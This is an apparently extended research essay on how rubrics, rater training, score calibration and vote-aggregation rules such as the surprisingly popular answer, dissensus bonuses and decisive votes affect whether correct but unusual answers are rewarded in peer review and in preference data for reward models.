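Several grading systems are designed not to penalise unexpected solutions. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, awards points for logical milestones that don't depend on the method. *QED-Nano* (2026) instructs the judge to match the steps of an alternative valid proof to the rubric steps that serve the same logical purpose. For law exams, *SoK* (2026) proposes separate scoring paths for alternative solutions. It also proposes judging later steps against the candidate's earlier decisions, so that candidates don't lose points repeatedly for one departure from the expected solution.

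Using several reference solutions is simpler but only protects methods that somebody has thought of. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) shows that the same reasoning by a model could get very different scores depending on which correct solution it was compared with. The researchers supplied several solutions where they could and counted the best match. A new method may match none of them, so the rubric also needs a criterion that any valid argument can meet.

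None of this helps if the reference answer is wrong. The physics benchmark *PHYRD* (2026) checks both the answer and the reference against the original question whenever they disagree. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for faulty rubrics by comparing them with the work of three families of AI models on spreadsheet tasks. AI reviewers audited 19 of the resulting repairs and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. They also found that the reference itself was wrong in 11 cases. But this method could miss a mistake that all the models share, or replace a correct but unusual reference with a common error.

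Criteria therefore protect correct answers best when the result is known and only the method is unusual. They help much less when the conclusion is unusual and nobody has checked it, because the rubric's author has to guess the correct conclusion. If the guess is wrong, the rubric can do more harm than a split panel of raters, some of whom would still reward the correct answer.

Someone who writes a rubric without knowing the right conclusion can still ask for evidence that a judge can check. For the Monty Hall problem, the rubric could require an answer to work out what happens for each possible position of the car, or to describe a simulation that anyone can repeat. An answer that says to switch can meet this criterion, but one that says switching makes no difference can meet it only by making an error that the judge might find. A rubric that instead required "explains that the two remaining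 doors are equally likely" would reward the popular mistake.

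## Would calibrating raters or combining their scores differently help?

A rubric can't correct a mistake that its author shares with the raters. Journals and funders have also tried to get better decisions from the same judges by training them, correcting their scores or combining the scores without averaging. Training and correction mainly make judges' scores more alike, which doesn't help an unusual correct answer if the judges already agree on a wrong one. Other ways of combining scores can get some of these answers accepted, but most also let more wrong answers through.

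### Training reviewers

In the *BMJ* trial with planted errors, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next test paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, there was no longer evidence of a benefit. The trained groups also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Rejection was the right verdict, but every test paper was full of planted errors, so the trial can't show whether training also made reviewers reject sound work.

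More intensive training has done no better. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a four-year trial at an emergency medicine journal, where some new reviewers could discuss their first three reviews with one of the journal's best reviewers. Editors later rated the mentored group's reviews at about 3.5 out of 5 and the other group's at 3.4. The medical evidence organisation Cochrane combined ten randomised trials and concluded in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers* that training may have little or no effect on review quality. Most of the trials were small, so a modest benefit is still possible. Aczel and colleagues also see little evidence that training works.

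It is less clear whether training makes reviewers agree more. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* finds a trial of brief training for grant reviewers fairly encouraging, though the reviewers scored summaries instead of full proposals. Cochrane considers the evidence from a video course for 75 reviewers too weak to tell.

Boudreau suspects that training fails because reviewers' main difficulty is judging new work under uncertainty, not a lack of instruction. If so, a short course won't teach a preference rater to recognise a correct proof in an unfamiliar field.

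### Training raters to follow a rule

Preference raters may be easier to train when they only have to apply a rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People watched pairs of short routes and chose the one they preferred in each pair.

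The researchers trained one group to choose the route that collected more points and another to choose the route with better decisions. A route can collect more points without having better decisions. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs of routes. Both groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did.

The training only partly carried over to a different game. People who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions followed their rule no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a harder rule and then a new game tired the second group. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards the points rule, while asking about decision-making made no clear difference.

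The experiments were small, and following the intended rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. The researchers had also taught everyone the value of each move and coin, so no one had to work it out. The results suggest that raters can learn to apply a rule such as "put correctness before style", but not that training helps them recognize the correct answer.

### The answer key decides what calibration teaches

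Calibration makes scores from different judges comparable. A developer might calibrate raters by testing them on pairs of answers with an agreed verdict and telling them which pairs they got wrong. The effect on unusual answers depends on where the agreed verdicts come from.

Suppose the key contains 100 pairs, and the agreed answer for each is the one most earlier raters chose. In five pairs, they chose a popular wrong answer over a correct unusual one. A new rater who judges every pair correctly scores 95, while one who makes the same five mistakes and gets the rest right scores 100. Based on these scores, the developer would retrain the better rater or stop hiring them.

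This feedback would probably increase the penalty on unusual answers. If it lowered the share of raters choosing the correct unusual answer from 40% to 30%, the wrong answer's lead in a Bradley-Terry model would grow from 0.41 to 0.85. With ideal training at β = 0.1, the odds of the correct answer would fall to 0.02% of their starting value, compared with 1.7% without the feedback.

A better key would contain only answers that a calculation, proof or program has shown to be right or wrong. It would include unusual answers of both kinds, because if all of them were right, raters would learn that unusual answers are always right. With 20 pairs in which the unusual answer is right and 20 in which it is wrong, a rater who always picked the usual answer, or always the unusual one, would get half of them right and would have to check the answers to score higher.

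But a balanced key could also mislead raters, because most unusual answers in real preference data may be wrong. If raters whose checks are right 70% of the time stopped considering this base rate, they would choose a wrong unusual answer over a correct usual one 30% of the time. In the earlier example, raters who used the base rate never made that mistake. A developer should tell raters how common correct unusual answers are, and score them separately on pairs where the unusual answer is correct and pairs where the usual one is. Because the gains in the *BMJ* trial faded, it would also make sense to mix verified pairs into raters' regular work instead of giving a single course.

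### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

A developer can also adjust raters' scores instead of calibrating the raters. Developers usually estimate how harsh each rater is from their average score, then add or subtract points to compensate. Suppose a strict rater takes 2 points off every answer, a lenient rater adds 1, and both take another 3 points off unusual answers.

| | Usual answer (deserves 6) | Unusual correct answer (deserves 8) |
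|---|---|---|
| Strict rater's score | 4 | 3 |
| Lenient rater's score | 7 | 6 |
| Either rater's score after correction | 6 | 5 |

Before the correction, the unusual answer wins if the lenient rater scores it and the strict rater scores the usual one. After the correction, the unusual answer always loses, even though it is better, because the correction removes the difference between the raters but not the 3-point penalty they share.

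Score correction can also go wrong when raters differ only in harshness. If a rater happened to get poor answers, their low average makes them look strict, and the correction raises scores that were right. Real raters differ in more complicated ways. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of a moderate reviewer whose 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. They quote an organiser of the 2012 ICML conference who tried correcting reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) instead estimates a separate scoring curve for each reviewer, but warns that very flexible curves can fit existing scores well and still generalise poorly.

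Wang and Shah also show that scores carry some information even when nobody knows how the reviewers use the scale. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. No fixed rule for picking the better paper is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, but a partly random one is. For example, if the scores differ by g, the rule could pick the higher-scoring paper with probability

½ × [1 + g/(1 + g)]

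For a gap of 0.5, this is 67%. The proof assumes that each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. A shared penalty on unusual work breaks this assumption, because reviewers then score some better papers below worse ones.

A rater's harshness cancels out when they choose between two answers, as it does for specialists, so both raters in the table put the usual answer ahead by 1. If raters also say how much better an answer is, correcting for differences between them may still help, because one person's "slightly better" can be another's "much better". Correction can't help if both raters prefer the wrong answer.

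### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find a correct answer that most people reject. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular. If 40% of raters choose an unusual answer but raters predicted, on average, that only 25% would, the rule picks the unusual answer.

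To see why this can work, suppose 40% of raters would choose the unusual answer if it were right and 10% would if it were wrong. Raters know these percentages but not whether the answer is right, so they predict that between 10% and 40% of raters will choose it. The actual share is higher than predicted if the answer is right and lower if it is wrong.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted. Weighting answers by confidence wouldn't have corrected the majority's mistake, because both sides were about equally confident.

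Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also helped with valuing art, where people hesitate to give high prices because they know most works are cheap. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The majority vote counted their shared knowledge once for every voter, as happens when raters each allow for the same base rate. The rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

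To use the rule, a developer would ask raters to choose an answer and then predict what share of other raters will choose it. The developer could then train the reward model on the winning answers, or subtract the expected log-odds from the actual ones. In the example, the unusual answer's actual share is 40% and its expected share is 25%, so it leads by ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.25/0.75) = 0.69. At β = 1, ideal training would double its odds instead of cutting them by a third. If only 10% of raters had chosen it, it would trail by 1.10. Prelec and colleagues didn't test this version.

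The rule depends on good predictions, which crowdworkers may not make. Only the general knowledge study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The average prediction was close to an even split for 81% of its questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. When raters predict an even split, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

It can also reward a false belief that is more common than people realise. If 15% of raters believe a conspiracy theory but raters expect only 10% to believe it, the rule picks the theory. When few people know the right answer, the rule needs a large panel. Among members of the public who wrote to Marilyn vos Savant, 8% accepted her answer to the Monty Hall problem. If people had expected 5% to accept it, a developer would need over 300 raters to be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't due to chance.

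### Predicting other reviewers' votes

*Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) adapts the idea to conferences, to correct for superficial features that sway reviewers, such as a long proof. The original rule isn't enough, because a conference has to rank papers and acceptance may be surprisingly popular for many of them. The rule also needs a large crowd, while a paper has only a few reviewers.

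Lu and Kong therefore measure how surprising the votes are. Let v be the share of reviewers who vote to accept. Let a be the share of acceptances that those reviewers predict, and b the share predicted by reviewers who vote to reject. The paper's score is

S = (v − q) / √[q(1 − q)(a − b)], where q = b / (b + 1 − a)

Here q is the share of acceptances that reviewers would expect before forming their own opinion. Subtracting it removes the effect of a bias that reviewers can predict, and the division compensates for papers whose reviewers are less reliable.

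Suppose two papers each get two votes to accept and one to reject. For a paper with a long, impressive proof, a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, so q = 0.625 and S = 0.19. For a paper with a short proof, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so q = 0.25 and S = 2.15. The paper with the short proof scores much higher because its two accept votes are more surprising.

Lu and Kong found in simulations that the method did better than averaging the ratings, but they assumed ideal reviewers who predict one another's biases correctly. The method also gives the lowest possible score to any paper that all three reviewers reject, whatever they predicted. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of accepting a good but odd paper, all three will reject it 22% of the time.

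Aczel and colleagues warn that encouraging reviewers to guess whether others will like a paper might discourage debate and lead to an "intellectual monoculture". Raters who think about other people's opinions may start to copy them. Asking raters to predict others' opinions only after they have submitted their own choice should reduce this risk, though raters who know the question is coming may still think about it beforehand.

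### Rewarding disagreement

Some funders worry that averaging scores favours safe projects that nobody dislikes. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked whether scientists would rather fund projects with more dissensus, meaning a wider spread of scores. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants ranked sets of four projects. Each project had a real summary and 30 invented reviewer scores, with the average and spread varied at random.

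The researchers cared most about the average score, but they also preferred more spread in the scores. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, if the variance rose by 1. For example, two projects had an average score of 6.3 and variances of 3.3 and 9.5. The NIH's method would rank both near the middle, but ranking by the researchers' preferences would put the low-variance project at the 44th percentile and the high-variance one at the 63rd.

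Researchers whose own work was closer to a project's subject liked disagreement among its reviewers more. For a given variance in scores, researchers did not favor a project more when the scores split into two camps. When a separate group of 250 researchers had to cut a project from their selection, they tended to drop one with more disagreement. Using the main group's preferences would have changed about 4–6% of funding decisions across four sets of scores.

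Carson and colleagues measured what scientists prefer, not which projects succeed, and only about 9% of the people they contacted completed the study. The scientists may have assumed that controversial projects are more original. Earlier studies of grant proposals and journal papers found that reviewers disagreed no more over novel work than over other work, so a bonus for disagreement might mostly go to projects that are controversial for other reasons.

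The bonus also doesn't work with pairwise votes. If raters split 40 to 60, the spread is the same for both answers, so it can't favour either. A developer would have to collect a separate score for each answer and rank answers by

average score + 0.1 × variance

Suppose all five raters give the usual answer 6 out of 9. Two give the unusual answer 9 and three give it 3, for an average of 5.4 and a variance of 8.64. With the bonus, the unusual answer scores 6.26 and beats the usual one, but so would a wrong answer with the same ratings.

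### Letting judges discuss

Discussion could help if a rater who has found the correct answer can explain it to the others. The evidence from peer review is mixed. Boudreau describes an Australian experiment in which two panels of four reviewers separately scored and discussed the same 60 fellowship applications. The panels agreed on 83% of the funding decisions, which Boudreau takes as a sign that panels are more consistent than individual reviewers. But two panels that each funded 10% of applications at random would agree 82% of the time, because both would reject most applications. In the mock NIH panels studied by Carnes and Pier, discussion made reviewers agree much more with others on their own panel, but not with other panels.

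Reviewers who don't meet can also value originality. In *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding*, Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary panel with reviewers who scored proposals alone. The two methods funded different proposals, but both groups gave originality a high priority.

For preference data, a developer could have raters discuss only the pairs they disagree on, with each side explaining its choice before anyone changes their vote. This should work best when raters can quickly test the unusual answer, such as by playing the Monty Hall game with cards. When they can't test it, they may give in to the majority or to a confident colleague who is wrong.

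### Decisive votes and lotteries

Carson and colleagues cite evidence that a single negative review lowers an otherwise highly rated proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%. A few funders have let individual reviewers get a proposal funded when others disagree, a power often called a golden ticket.

One example is Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for unorthodox research. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three reviewers independently rate each anonymous application, and a reviewer can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. The Villum Foundation (2022) reserves this vote for "truly extraordinary" applications on its review form and requires a written comment.

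In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) distinguishes between tickets that reviewers use before they know their colleagues' views and tickets they use during or after a discussion. An early ticket is more independent, but the reviewer may waste it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway. A late ticket avoids this, but the reviewer may not dare to use it after hearing that everyone else dislikes the proposal. There is little evidence on whether either kind leads to better research. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes a project to evaluate the Danish programme, but Feliciani points out that so few proposals depend on a ticket that measuring its effect could take many years.

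A developer could give each rater one decisive vote per 100 pairs and require a reason for each use. The limit caps the damage, since 50 raters with one vote each could let through at most 50 wrong answers.

Other funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and a random draw decides between those they can't separate. Stafford argues in *Distributed Peer Review* that luck already plays a large part in funding, and a lottery makes this explicit. A lottery also gives an unusual proposal near the cut-off a fair chance, but it can't save one that reviewers have already rejected for being strange.

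Lotteries make less sense for preference data than for grants, because a developer can record that raters were split, while a funder has to either fund a project or turn it down. Tossing a coin to label a tied pair has the same average effect on a Bradley-Terry model as recording half a win for each answer, but adds noise.

### How many wrong answers each rule lets through

To compare these rules, suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs, each with a usual and an unusual answer, only one of which is correct. The unusual answer is correct in 100 pairs and wrong in 900. Each rater independently chooses the unusual answer 40% of the time when it is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong. For the surprisingly popular rule, raters expect 25% of votes to go to the unusual answer. For the dissensus bonus, raters give the usual answer a 6, and give the unusual answer a 9 if they prefer it and a 3 if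 they don't.

| Rule | Correct unusual answers chosen (out of 100) | Wrong unusual answers let through (out of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 raters | 32 | 8 |
| Majority of 25 raters | 15 | 0 |
| Coin toss when 5 raters split 3–2 | 38 | 37 |
| Surprisingly popular answer or dissensus bonus, 5 raters | 66 | 73 |
| Surprisingly popular answer, 25 raters | 93 | 9 |
| Discussion among 5 raters, if a supporter's argument persuades the panel 80% of the time when sound and 10% when unsound | 74 | 37 |
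| Unlimited decisive votes, 5 raters | 92 | 369 |
| A specialist who is right 90% of the time judges any unusual answer chosen by at least 1 of 5 raters | 83 | 37 |

With only five raters, the surprisingly popular rule finds twice as many correct unusual answers as a majority vote, but makes more mistakes overall (107 versus 76). With 25 raters, it makes 16 mistakes. It therefore seems best suited to a small set of important pairs for which a developer can collect many ratings. Unlimited decisive votes are far too permissive on their own, but they work reasonably well for nominating pairs for a specialist to check, which would mean checking 461 of the 1,000 pairs.

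All these gains depend on raters choosing correct unusual answers more often than wrong ones. If they chose both 10% of the time, every rule that only counts votes would let through the same share of each. The developer would then need judges who can tell the answers apart, or a way to check the answers without judges.
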